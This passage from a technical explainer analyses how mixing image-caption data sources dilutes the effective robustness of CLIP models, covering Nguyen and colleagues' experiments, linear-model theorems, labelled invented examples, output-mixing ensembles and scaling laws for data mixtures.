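The results so far might be specific to LAION, whose builders used OpenAI's CLIP model to choose its pairs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ratio experiment with YFCC and RedCaps, which were both built without CLIP filtering. Different ratios again gave different trends, all between those of YFCC alone and RedCaps alone.

Dilution also affects results on photographs, not just drawings. Mixing YFCC into RedCaps reduces RedCaps's advantage on ObjectNet, which contains only photographs, just as mixing YFCC into LAION reduces LAION's advantage on renditions.

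Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on six sources, and on each shift it had less effective robustness than a model trained only on the best source for that shift. They drew 2.7 million pairs from each of Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, stock images and two collections from the general web, for a total of 16.2 million. This mixture covered a much wider range of pictures and captions than a mixture of two sources.

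On each test, the six-source mixture is compared with the best single source for that test, such as Shutterstock on ImageNet-Sketch or RedCaps on ObjectNet, although each of these supplies only a sixth of the mixture's pairs. A mixture can therefore do worse in all these comparisons and still be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which shift to expect.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained CLIP on three mixtures of three sources each. One combined 5 million pairs each from YFCC, LAION and CC-12M. The other two combined 3 million pairs each from YFCC, Conceptual Captions and either Shutterstock or RedCaps. They used these models mainly to check whether averaging the class scores of separately trained models can predict a mixture's trend.

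### The same pattern without captions

All these experiments used CLIP, so the result could have come from the captions or the contrastive loss. To check, Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with image classifiers, which learn from labelled images instead. They trained ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and mixtures of the two. Every training set had 50,000 images. They varied the number of epochs to get models of different accuracy, then tested each model on both the CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 test sets.

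In a plot of one accuracy against the other, the models trained on a mixture fell on a line between those of the two sources. Dilution can therefore occur without text or a contrastive loss, and with only ten classes.

The two sources, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, overlap. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) built CINIC-10 by combining CIFAR-10 with shrunken pictures from ImageNet. According to *Tom* (2021), which tests a training algorithm on CINIC-10, the dataset contains all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and 210,000 from ImageNet. CIFAR-10 therefore makes up 22% of CINIC-10, and an equal mixture of the two datasets would be about 61% CIFAR-10 images if they were drawn at random.

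The experiment is therefore closer to another ratio sweep than to a mixture of two independent sources. The three training sets contain roughly 100%, 61% and 22% CIFAR-10 images, with ImageNet images making up the rest, and their trends fall in that order. The sweep lacks a set made only of the ImageNet images.

Dilution was also easier to predict in this experiment than in the CLIP ones. Each source has a test set of the same kind as its own images, so a model trained on both would naturally fall between models trained on only one. CINIC-10 has the higher line when CIFAR-10 is the reference test set, but swapping the axes reverses the order, so even which source counts as more robust depends on the choice of reference. LAION was not collected to resemble ImageNet-R, nor YFCC to resemble ImageNet, so the effect of mixing them was much less obvious in advance. The small experiment is good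 evidence that dilution doesn't require captions, but it adds less evidence that dilution is general.

### What dilution means exactly

Let T_A(x) be the accuracy on a shifted test that source A's trend predicts for a model with reference accuracy x. Define T_B(x) in the same way for source B and T_M(x) for a mixture of the two. The finding is that

$$\min\big(T_A(x),\,T_B(x)\big) \;\le\; T_M(x) \;\le\; \max\big(T_A(x),\,T_B(x)\big)$$

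Subtracting the baseline prediction β(x) from all three turns this into a statement about effective robustness, with the same order whatever the baseline.

The inequality applies to each distribution shift separately. If A is more robust on sketches and B on unusual viewpoints, the mixture is worse than A but better than B on sketches, and worse than B but better than A on unusual viewpoints. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources share one trend, so the two limits are practically equal and mixing dilutes robustness very little.

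The inequality also compares models at the same reference accuracy, so it doesn't imply that a mixture must produce a less accurate model on ImageNet or the shifted test. Nguyen and colleagues drew their pairs at random, so the result doesn't cover every way of combining data. In the dissertation, Nguyen describes the finding as a result about "naively mixing" sources, and the original study had already suggested that choosing individual samples from each source might avoid the problem.

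The experiments establish the inequality only for the combinations they cover, by comparing fitted lines. Nguyen and colleagues also give a proof for a much simpler kind of classifier, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of these sources.

### Could more data make up for the dilution?

Doubling the data to 30 million pairs left the mixture's trend line where it was, but it probably moved the models further along that line, perhaps far enough to make up for the line's lower position. Someone choosing a dataset can't tell from the trend alone whether it did.

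Nguyen and colleagues discuss only where the trends lie and give no accuracies for these models. The plots in Nguyen's dissertation weakly suggest that the larger mixture may have reached higher ImageNet accuracy. For ImageNet-R, the labels on the ImageNet axis reach 75% in the plot that includes the 30-million-pair models, but only 65% in the plot of the ratio sweep, which leaves them out. For ImageNet-Sketch, the labels stop at 40% in both. However, the range of an axis is poor evidence for where the points lie.

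It is possible to work out how much accuracy a mixture would need to gain. Suppose the best source and the mixture have parallel trends on probit axes, with slope m, and the mixture's line is lower by δ. The mixture gives the higher shifted accuracy if

$$\Phi^{-1}(x_{\text{mixture}}) - \Phi^{-1}(x_{\text{best}}) > \frac{\delta}{m}$$

where the two x's are the models' ImageNet accuracies.

The single-source results in *ITO* allow a rough estimate of the effect of mixing. Plain CLIP models trained on CC-12M and YFCC both scored about 36.5% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-R the CC-12M model scored 45.6% and the YFCC model 22.9%. If a mixture's line ran exactly halfway between theirs on the probit scale, a model trained on that mixture would score about 33.5% on ImageNet-R at the same ImageNet accuracy. If the line had a slope of 1, the model would need about 49% on ImageNet to match the CC-12M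 model's 45.6% on ImageNet-R.

That is a large gain to expect from doubling the data. If error fell as a power of dataset size with an exponent of 0.2, doubling the data would raise ImageNet accuracy from 36.5% to only about 45%. The halfway position, the slope and the exponent are all assumptions, so this calculation doesn't predict how a real mixture would perform. It does suggest that when two sources are as far apart as these, the extra data may not make up for the dilution, though it easily could if the sources were closer together.

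In practice, whether to mix sources depends on whether the better source has run out. Nguyen and colleagues' LAION data were a random sample of a much larger collection, so someone with the computing power to train on 30 million pairs could have taken all of them from LAION. That model should stay on the higher line and take about as much computing power to train as the mixture, but the study does not include it. RedCaps has fewer than 30 million pairs in total. For someone who prefers it, adding another source may be the only way to raise accuracy much further, and some loss of effective robustness could be acceptable.

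### Best on average, or best in the worst case

A model usually has to handle more than one kind of image, and the people who build its training dataset may not know which kinds. They might care about the model's average robustness across shifts or its robustness on its worst shift. The fact that mixing sources dilutes robustness on each shift does not determine whether mixing improves either measure.

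The following example is invented. The numbers are effective robustness in percentage points, for models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Invented training data | Sketches | Odd viewpoints | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 14 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Source B | 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Mixture 1, halfway on both shifts | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Mixture 2, nearer the better source on both | 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

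Both mixtures fit the finding, since neither is the best choice for sketches or for odd viewpoints. But each source is weak on one of these two shifts, and mixing raises the weak score, so both mixtures have a better worst-case score than either source. Mixture 2 also has the best average.

The averages of the two mixtures differ for a simple reason. Write r_A,s for source A's effective robustness on shift s, and suppose that on every shift the mixture lies the same fraction w of the way from B to A. Then its robustness on each shift, and therefore its average, is a weighted mean of the sources' values:

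$$r_{M,s} = w\,r_{A,s} + (1-w)\,r_{B,s}, \qquad \bar r_M = w\,\bar r_A + (1-w)\,\bar r_B$$

A weighted mean of two averages cannot exceed the larger one, and Mixture 1 is such a mean, with w equal to one half. To have the best average, a mixture has to lie closer to A on the shift where A is strong and closer to B on the shift where B is strong. This could happen if a model needed only a modest number of drawings to learn most of what it can from them. In the simplified classifier that Nguyen and colleagues use to explain dilution, a mixture lies the same fraction of the way between A and B on every shift, measured by the slopes of the trends, so the best source on average would remain the best. It is an open question whether real CLIP models behave this way, because the answer depends on distances between the lines that the study does not give.

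Nguyen and colleagues compare the mixture with a different best source for each shift, and do not measure the average or the worst case across shifts. Two of their recommendations therefore go further than the mixing experiments support. They advise taking more samples from the "higher-quality" sources, and they state that sampling at random from all sources for the sake of diversity does not produce a better dataset. Both make sense for someone preparing for one known shift, but if the goal is protection against several, the single-source results leave it unclear which source has the higher quality. An equal mixture of all six might have the best worst case.

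Measuring this would first require choosing how to combine the four shifts and whether to use accuracy or effective robustness. A plain average would count drawings twice, because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap, and so would favour Shutterstock or LAION over RedCaps. The worst case is less sensitive to this overlap, but the answer could still depend on the measure, because the test set with the lowest accuracy may not be the one with the least effective robustness.

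## Why does a mixture land between its sources?

Nguyen and colleagues explain the result using a much simpler learner than CLIP, a linear classifier that separates two classes. They prove that all such classifiers trained on the same source fall on the same line, regardless of the number of training examples (Theorem 1), and that the slope of a mixture's line lies between the slopes of its sources' lines (Theorem 2).

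### Each source as a direction

In this model an image is a vector x of D numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The images from one source follow the rule

$$x = y\,\theta + \frac{\|\theta\|}{\rho}\,z$$

where θ is a vector specific to the source, ‖θ‖ is its length, and z is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. One class clusters around θ and the other around −θ. The number ρ sets how far the clusters stand apart compared with the noise, and ρ² is the signal-to-noise ratio.

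The direction of θ represents the features that distinguish the two classes in that source. If the classes are strawberries and brooms, colour separates them well in photographs, but a pencil sketch leaves only the outline. A source with many sketches would have a θ that points more towards outlines. The reference test also has its own direction r and ratio ρ_r, and the shifted test has direction s and ratio ρ_s.

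The classifier is a vector θ̂, and it predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨x, θ̂⟩. Nguyen and colleagues do not analyse any particular training algorithm. They assume that training on n examples yields the source's direction plus a random error:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \frac{\xi\,\|\theta\|}{\rho\sqrt{n}}\,z'$$

The error z′ has the same form as z and matters less as n grows. The quantity ξ measures how much randomness the training method adds. The simplest method multiplies each image by its label and averages the results, which gives ξ = 1.

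### Why one source gives one line

A prediction on the reference test is right when y⟨x, θ̂⟩ is positive. This quantity has mean ⟨r, θ̂⟩ and standard deviation ‖r‖‖θ̂‖/ρ_r, so for Gaussian noise

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{reference accuracy}) = \rho_r\cos(r,\hat\theta)$$

Miller and colleagues derive the same formula for linear classifiers. Other kinds of noise give nearly the same result in many dimensions, because the inner product sums many small independent contributions. That is also why the probit is the right scale.

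The training error changes the angle in a simple way. In a space of many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to r, s and θ, so it makes θ̂ longer but hardly changes its inner products with the test directions. The length of θ̂ becomes ‖θ‖ times the square root of 1 + ξ²D/(ρ²n), which gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{reference accuracy}) = \frac{\rho_r\cos(r,\theta)}{\sqrt{1+\xi^2 D/(\rho^2 n)}}$$

The shifted accuracy follows the same formula with s in place of r. Dividing one by the other removes the square root, and with it n and ξ:

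$$\text{slope} = \frac{\rho_s\cos(s,\theta)}{\rho_r\cos(r,\theta)}$$

This is Theorem 1. More data or a less noisy method moves a model along its line, and only a change in the direction of θ moves it to another line. In the proof, n and D grow together in a fixed proportion.

Nguyen and colleagues print a different accuracy formula, which multiplies ρ_r cos(r, θ) by ρ√(n/D)/ξ. It omits the test noise along the true direction θ. If ρ_r is 1, signal and noise are equally strong along r, and even a classifier that points exactly along r is right only 84% of the time, but under the printed formula accuracy would approach 100% with enough training data. With four examples per dimension, ρ and ξ both equal to 1 and θ parallel to r, the printed formula gives 98% and the corrected one 81%. The error does not affect either theorem, because the missing factor is the same for both tests and cancels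 in the slope, so it matters only when someone uses the model to compare accuracies.

Theorem 1 suggests why all six sources share one trend on ImageNet-V2. If r and s point the same way and the shifted images are just noisier, the two cosines are equal for every source, and the slope is ρ_s/ρ_r whatever the training data. This fits ImageNet-V2, which copied ImageNet's collection procedure and came out slightly harder. On sketches or odd viewpoints, r and s point in different directions, so the slope can differ between sources.

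In the earlier Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, the slope did not depend on the training data, but they simulated an exception that their theorem did not cover. They trained logistic regression on examples from the reference distribution and added 0, 50 or 100 examples from a source closer to the shifted test. The added examples raised accuracy on the shifted test and lowered it on the reference distribution, and the models for each amount fell roughly on a separate line.

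### Why the mixture's slope lies in between

Suppose a share w of the training examples comes from source A and the rest from source B. Nguyen and colleagues assume that training then recovers the weighted average of the two directions, wθ_A + (1 − w)θ_B, plus random error. The length of this average cancels in the ratio of the cosines, so the slope is a constant times

$$\frac{a+c}{b+d}, \qquad a = w\langle s,\theta_A\rangle,\quad b = w\langle r,\theta_A\rangle,\quad c = (1-w)\langle s,\theta_B\rangle,\quad d = (1-w)\langle r,\theta_B\rangle$$

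For source A alone the fraction is a/b, and for source B alone it is c/d. Theorem 2 therefore comes down to the fact that adding the tops and the bottoms of two fractions gives a fraction between them:

$$\frac{a+c}{b+d} = \frac{b}{b+d}\cdot\frac{a}{b} + \frac{d}{b+d}\cdot\frac{c}{d}$$

If b and d are positive, the two weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. For the same reason, a footballer's goals per match over a season lie between the rates for the two halves.

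Nguyen and colleagues do not state the condition that b and d are positive. Their proof shows that the slope moves in only one direction as w goes from 0 to 1, but this fails if the denominator passes through zero. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and d = −1, the sources' fractions are 0.5 and −1, but the combined fraction is 2. A negative d means that source B alone would do worse than guessing on the reference test. The condition does not cause a problem for the CLIP experiments, where every model on the trends reached at least 10% on ImageNet.

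The theorem's conclusion also holds under weaker assumptions. Any positive weights on θ_A and θ_B give a slope between those of the two sources, so a training method that gave one source more weight than its share of the data would only move the mixture's slope closer to that source's.

The weights also determine where the mixture lands, which is a fraction b/(b + d) of the way from B's slope to A's. This fraction changes smoothly with w and does not depend on the total number of pairs, which matches the ratio sweep and the agreement between the mixtures of 15 and 30 million pairs. But an equal mixture need not lie halfway. If ⟨r, θ_A⟩ is twice ⟨r, θ_B⟩, an equal mixture lies two thirds of the way to A, and a mixture with 20% of its pairs from A lies a third of the way.

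The shifted direction s does not appear in the fraction, so in the model a given mixture lands the same fraction of the way between its sources on every shift.

### A lower line with higher accuracy

An invented example shows what Theorem 2 does not determine. The reference direction is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the shifted direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), both of length 1. The accuracies assume Gaussian noise, unlimited training data and ρ_r = ρ_s = 2.

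| Training data (invented) | Vector | Slope | Cosine with reference | Cosine with shifted | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 92.1% | 80.2% |
| Source B | (1, 0.2, 0, 1) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 91.9% | 85.6% |
| Equal mixture | (1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 94.8% | 86.6% |

By Theorem 2, the mixture's slope lies exactly halfway between those of its sources, but the mixture is more accurate than either source on both tests. This is because the third and fourth coordinates each represent a peculiarity of one source, perhaps a habit of its photographers, that is useless on both tests, and averaging halves both peculiarities. Without those two coordinates, the mixture's cosines would lie between those of its sources on both tests.

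The mixture still has less effective robustness than source B. If B's line continued to 94.8% reference accuracy, it would predict 89.2% on the shifted test, 2.6 points more than the mixture achieves. But in this example, B's reference accuracy stops at 91.9% even with unlimited data, so the mixture is the better choice for someone who wants the highest score on the shifted test.

With less training data, B can beat the mixture on the shifted test. If the noise in every training coordinate has variance 2, close to a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and both training sets are the same size, the mixture beats B on that test only above about 3.2 examples per dimension. Below that, random error is much larger than the effect of the peculiarities that mixing removes, so B's better direction matters more. The mixture still beats B on the reference test at any size.

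### With many classes the theorem can fail

Two sources can have different strengths across ImageNet's classes. The earlier results for flowers and cars show how large such differences can be. Theorem 2 applies to each pair of classes separately, but not to accuracy averaged over several pairs.

Suppose one task is to distinguish two kinds of flower and another is to distinguish two kinds of car. Source A's inner products with the reference and shifted directions are 3 and 2.7 for flowers, and 1 and 0.3 for cars, so its slope is 0.9 on flowers and 0.3 on cars. Source B has the same numbers with flowers and cars swapped. An equal mixture of the two has inner products of 2 and 1.5 on each task, so its slope is 0.75 on both.

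If the models have the same average reference accuracy, 84.1%, and each model's vectors have equal length on the two tasks, the mixture scores 77.3% on the shifted tests and each source alone scores 75.7%. On each task, the mixture's slope lies between those of the sources but closer to the better one, which is enough to put its combined result above both.

So the theorem does not guarantee dilution on a test with many classes, such as ImageNet-R. CLIP mixtures showed dilution anyway, but that is a separate empirical finding. The better source for a shift may have been better for most classes at once, which would be expected if its advantage came from having more drawings in general rather than from covering particular subjects.

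### Networks can treat drawings and photographs differently

A linear classifier applies the same weights to every image. A neural network can in principle recognise that an image is a drawing and then use what it learned from drawings. Work on combining models trained on different sources shows why this could matter. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) proves that no fixed weighted average of the source models does well even in very simple problems, when the test images come from an unknown blend of the sources. What does work is to let the weights vary with the input:

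$$h(x) = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,P_k(x)}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,P_j(x)}\,h_k(x)$$

Here h_k is the model for source k, P_k(x) is the probability of meeting input x in that source, and the λ's are fixed shares. Each model therefore has the most influence on inputs typical of its own source. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012) tests this rule on artificial data and on a sentiment-analysis dataset. In one artificial problem, the rule selects the right model based on the quadrant a point falls in. In other experiments, two models were each trained on 1,000 points from a single source, and their combination could do much better than either model alone.

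A mixture of LAION and YFCC falls below LAION's line on renditions, but this doesn't show that CLIP failed to learn such a rule. Suppose a network kept what it learned from the two sources perfectly separate. Adding YFCC's photographs to LAION would improve its accuracy on ImageNet and leave its accuracy on drawings unchanged. In the plot, the model would move right without moving up, so it would end up below LAION's line. Its effective robustness would fall without any loss of accuracy on drawings.

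The same dilution could therefore occur because the added source interferes with what the model knows about drawings, or because it helps only with photographs. Comparing the raw ImageNet-R accuracies of the LAION model and the model trained on the 30-million-pair mixture would distinguish these explanations, since both models saw the same LAION pairs, but those accuracies are unreported.

Interference could also occur because the network has too little capacity for all the sources. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) analyzes a linear model with a limited number of parameters, for which the sources compete. The error on each source has one part that depends on how much of this capacity the source gets, and another that falls with the number of examples from that source alone. If this explanation is right, mixing should hurt a larger network less. The CLIP mixtures in the six-source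 study all used a ResNet-50 image encoder, so they do not test this prediction.

The theory also assumes that the noise has the same variance in every direction. Miller and colleagues show that if the variance instead differs by direction and the shift adds equal noise in all directions, the ratio of the two probit accuracies depends on which features the classifier relies on, so no single line holds for all classifiers. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, can then improve robustness. The training algorithm would therefore matter in that setting, contrary to Theorem 1. Nguyen and colleagues list this extension as future work, along with more classes and more complex classifiers.

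Finally, every line in their model passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, the score for guessing between two classes, so sources can differ only in slope. They say that earlier experiments also found lines meeting at the point of random guessing, but they did not test CLIP's trends at such low accuracy.

### Adding captions to the theory

Unlike the linear classifier, which learns from labels, CLIP learns from captions. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue et al., 2023) gives a theory that includes captions and allows many classes. It assumes linear encoders for both images and text and a simplified version of CLIP's loss. After training, the similarity between an image with features u and a text with features v is approximately uᵀCv. The matrix C is the cross-covariance of the training data, which measures how strongly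 each image feature varies with each caption feature.

Xue and colleagues compare contrastive training with ordinary training on labels. In their first example, cows vary a lot in appearance but nearly always stand on plain green grass. A classifier trained on labels relies more on the grass because the grass varies less. It gets at most two thirds of the images right when the background no longer depends on the class. Under the same assumptions, with the variance of the cow feature set to 1, a contrastively trained model gets at least 81% right, and no model could exceed 85%.

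They do not analyse mixtures of sources, but their loss allows a short calculation. If a share w of the pairs comes from source A, the cross-covariance of the pooled data is

$$C = w\,C_A + (1-w)\,C_B + w(1-w)\,\delta_I\,\delta_T^{\top}$$

where δ_I is the difference between the sources' average image features and δ_T the difference between their average caption features. The first two terms average what the sources teach, just as the linear classifier averages their directions. The third has no counterpart in that model. It raises the similarity between images and captions that share the style of one source, whatever they show.

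This extra term is often harmless in zero-shot classification. If the prompts for all classes are equally close to the style of source A, the term adds the same amount to every class score and the prediction stays the same. It can cause errors when a class name is typical of one source. For instance, if flower names are much more common in Flickr captions than in those of the other sources, a picture that looks like a Flickr photograph would get a slightly higher score for every flower, even if it shows no flowers.

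Captions can also make a mixture's accuracy jump instead of moving smoothly between its sources' accuracies. In a second example from Xue and colleagues, each class appears with a misleading feature. For instance, every training picture in the tree class has green leaves, but pictures of other classes, such as wolves, sometimes show bare trees in the background. A contrastively trained model can learn from these backgrounds that trees need not be green, but only if the captions mention the trees. Accuracy under the shift is 100% if captions mention such details with a probability above a certain threshold, and at most 50% below it.

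For illustration, suppose the formula has 202 classes and a threshold of 44%. Suppose also that source A's captions mention background details 70% of the time and source B's 20%. An equal mixture mentions them 45% of the time, which is above the threshold, so it is as robust as A. If only 40% of the pairs come from A, the rate drops to 40%, which is below the threshold, and the mixture does no better than B's bound. CLIP's trend moved gradually in the ratio sweep, so real data evidently do not have a single threshold for all classes.

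Xue and colleagues also dispute Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions and the contrastive loss contribute little to robustness. Xue's group trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using Conceptual Captions and COCO, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Replacing the captions with class labels lowered robustness. But the experiment is much smaller than training CLIP from scratch, and the contrastive models had lower reference accuracy than the label-trained models, so it mainly qualifies the earlier conclusion rather than overturning it.

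### When the sources share one rule

In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, each source has its own θ, so every added source pulls the classifier towards a different answer. By contrast, *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies sources that all follow the same true rule and differ only in how often each feature appears and how noisy the labels are. The task is regression, or predicting a number instead of a class.

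In the simplest version, where the features vary independently and there are enough data to estimate all of them, the lowest achievable error on the target test is, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{error} \approx \sum_j \frac{q_j}{\sum_i n_i\,c_{ij}/\sigma_i^2}$$

Here q_j is the strength of feature j in the test data, and c_ij is its strength in source i, which supplies n_i examples with label noise of variance σ_i². The denominator of each fraction is the total information about that feature. Every source adds to this total, so extra data never hurts the best possible learner.

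In an invented example with two features and noise of variance 1, the features have strengths 1 and 0.01 in the target source and 0.5 each in a second source. By the formula, 20,000 examples from either source alone give an error of about 0.00010. With 10,000 from each, the error falls to about 0.00007, because the second source is rich in the feature that is rare in the target source.

Wu and colleagues also show that a mixture can improve the exponent of the scaling law, so its advantage keeps growing as data is added. This requires a particular relation between how quickly features become rare in each source and how fast the two datasets grow. In their experiments with language models, suitable mixtures reduced the error on the target text faster than either source alone.

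These results do not contradict Theorem 2, because they concern the error on one test, not the position of a trend line. A mixture can have both the lower error and the lower line, as in the four-coordinate example. In other work, the benefit of mixing also depends on agreement between the sources. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a proof that one model trained on all sources has a tighter error bound than separate models if the sources are similar enough and the model has enough capacity. Wu and colleagues cite a result by Jagadeesan and colleagues that scaling can get worse at large dataset sizes when the sources' labels follow different objectives.

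*Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) considers a different condition, whether the test data could be a blend of the training sources. Its upper bound on the error is tighter when they could be. This may help explain why a source with drawings is so valuable for ImageNet-R, but an upper bound cannot show where a mixture will land between its sources.

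It is unclear whether web sources teach a model the same rule. Flickr and Shutterstock agree on what a strawberry is, which suggests that they do. But a model with limited data may learn colour from one source and outline from the other, and then the two directions differ even though the labels agree. The small experiment with CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 points to this second possibility, because both datasets use the same ten classes and their mixture still landed between them.

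## Can a mixture's robustness be predicted without training on it?

Six sources can be combined into 57 mixtures of two or more, even if every source supplies the same number of pairs. Training a CLIP model on each mixture would take about 31 times as much compute as training one on each source. Nguyen and colleagues found that the single-source models may be enough to predict a mixture's robustness. When they averaged the class scores of separately trained models, which they call output mixing, the accuracies fell on the trend of a single model trained on the mixture.

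### From separate models to one prediction

For YFCC and LAION, the procedure starts with one CLIP model per source and a copy of each model (a checkpoint) saved at the same epoch. Both models score the same image against the same class names. If s_A(c) and s_B(c) are their scores for class c, the ensemble's score is

$$s(c) = w\,s_A(c) + (1-w)\,s_B(c), \qquad w = \tfrac12$$

and it predicts the class with the highest s(c). Suppose the image is a sketch of a broom. Model A scores "broom" 0.30 and "mop" 0.24, while model B scores them 0.25 and 0.27. The averages are 0.275 and 0.255, so the ensemble answers "broom". A prevails because it separates the two classes more widely, so equal weights do not guarantee equal influence.

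Testing the ensemble on ImageNet and on a shifted test set gives one point in the plot, and repeating this with checkpoints from other epochs gives more points. When the YFCC and LAION models were weighted equally, their ensembles closely followed the trend of models trained on equal numbers of pairs from both sources. This held on all four shifts, including ImageNet-R, where the two sources' lines are far apart.

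Nguyen and colleagues then tried the method on larger mixtures and on ordinary image classifiers. In every case the ensemble fell on the trend of the corresponding mixture.

| Models in the ensemble | Mixture with the same trend | Last model's vote | Its source's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC; LAION | Equal numbers from both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| YFCC 5M + LAION 5M; CC-12M 5M | All 15 million pairs | 1/2 | 1/3 |
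| YFCC 3M + CC-12M 3M; Shutterstock 3M | All 9 million pairs | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| YFCC 3M + CC-12M 3M; RedCaps 3M | All 9 million pairs | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Six models, one per source, 2.7M each | All 16.2 million pairs | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| CIFAR-10; CINIC-10 | Equal numbers from both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

They judged the agreement from plots and did not report how far the ensembles were from the trend. They also varied w from 0 to 1, but compared only the equal-weight ensembles with a trained mixture. Their advice to use ensembles in the search for "the right mixing strategy" therefore assumes that, for example, a 20% weight on the LAION model corresponds to a mixture with 20% LAION pairs. They had already trained that mixture for the ratio sweep, so the comparison would have taken little extra compute.

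### Why the two kinds of mixing agree in a linear model

In the linear classifier that Nguyen and colleagues use to explain dilution, output mixing and input mixing are the same thing. The score of an image x is its inner product with the trained vector, so averaging scores is the same as averaging vectors:

$$w\langle x,\hat\theta_A\rangle + (1-w)\langle x,\hat\theta_B\rangle = \langle x,\; w\hat\theta_A + (1-w)\hat\theta_B\rangle$$

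With the simplest training method, the trained vector is a mean over the examples, so training on the pooled data gives the average of the two sources' vectors, weighted by the number of examples in each source. If w is A's share of the data, the ensemble and the model trained on the pool are the same classifier.

This depends on the training method as well as on linearity. For regressions fitted by least squares, with data matrices X_A and X_B and G = XᵀX for each, the pooled solution is

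$$W_{\text{pool}} = (G_A+G_B)^{-1}(G_A W_A + G_B W_B)$$

*Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) uses these matrices to merge linear models. If there is one feature, with G_A = 9, G_B = 1, W_A = 1 and W_B = 0, pooled training gives a weight of 0.9, while a plain average gives 0.5. The source in which the feature varies more has more influence, even if both sources have the same number of examples.

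In CLIP, an ensemble also lacks the shared-style term that pooling adds in Xue and colleagues' simplified loss, because neither model was trained to compare a Flickr picture with a caption from another site. Deep networks also differ from the linear case because their scores are not linear in their weights, and a network trained on both sources can learn features that neither separate model has. The agreement in CLIP is therefore an experimental result, and the linear model only makes it less surprising.

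### Half the vote for a third of the data

The three-source ensembles match well even though their votes do not equal the data shares. The CC-12M model had half the vote, but CC-12M supplied only a third of the pairs in the mixture. In the linear model with the simplest training method, the correct weights would be two thirds for the YFCC and LAION model and one third for the CC-12M model.

The error may be too small to see in a scatter plot. By the earlier calculation from *ITO*'s results, a mixture halfway between CC-12M and YFCC would score 33.5% on ImageNet-R, against 45.6% for CC-12M alone. If LAION's line coincides with CC-12M's, the same figure applies to the YFCC and LAION mixture. Moving a third of the way from that midpoint to CC-12M gives 37.4%, and moving half the way gives 39.4%, a difference of only two points. Alternatively, the model trained on 10 million pairs may separate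 the classes more widely than the one trained on 5 million, which would give it more influence than its nominal half.

The mismatch would matter more for someone who adds sources one at a time and always gives the new source the same weight as all the earlier ones combined. After six sources, the last would have half the total weight and the first only 1/32. The six-model ensemble avoids this by setting each weight to the source's share of the data.

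### The trend is only half of a forecast

Output mixing predicts which line a mixture's models will lie on but not where on that line they will fall, so we cannot use it to tell whether extra data would make up for dilution. The ensemble's accuracy does not reliably predict the accuracy of a model trained on the mixture. Each model in the ensemble may have seen fewer pairs than the mixture's model, which lowers the ensemble's accuracy, while averaging cancels some of the models' separate mistakes, which raises it. These two effects may not balance in a deep network.

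Scaling laws for mixtures address the other half of the forecast. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, predict a model's loss on a chosen target from its size, the amount of training data and the mixture. Their simpler formula is

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where h_i is the share of source i, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (pieces of text or image). The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to small training runs. Only the second term depends on the mixture, so the best recipe is the same at every scale. In a second version, A and B also depend on the shares, and the best recipe can change as the model or the dataset grows.

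One of their experiments used image-caption data from four sources: noisy alt-text, two higher-quality collections and synthetic captions. They fitted the formulas to models with 89 to 531 million parameters and predicted the losses of models with 1.1 billion. The second version's predictions were off by 0.6% on average for the alt-text, about 1% for each of the higher-quality collections and 5.9% for the synthetic captions. A large model trained on the recommended mixture did better than one trained on equal shares of the four sources.

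Shukor and colleagues needed about 10 runs to fit the formula for three or four sources and about 20 for six or eight. Each run has to train on a mixture, so for six sources the method needs more models than output mixing does, although the models can be small. The vision models in this experiment learned to predict image and text tokens in sequence instead of using CLIP's contrastive loss. The formula predicts loss, not zero-shot accuracy. Predicting effective robustness would take two forecasts, one for ImageNet and one for the shifted test, and small errors in each could hide the gap between two mixtures' trends.

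A later formula includes interference between sources explicitly. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted it to 268 runs on text, images and audio. It multiplies the effective amount of data of type m by

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{k\ne m} v_{k\to m}\,h_k\Big)$$

so a negative v_{k→m} means that data of type k make the data of type m less useful. The effect can differ by direction: images strongly interfered with learning from audio, while audio hardly affected the other two. In three runs outside the fitted range, eight of nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the observed ones. Separate coefficients like these could express an added website that helps with photographs and hinders with drawings, but Khandelwal and colleagues fitted them to types of data, which differ far more than Flickr and Reddit do.

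### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

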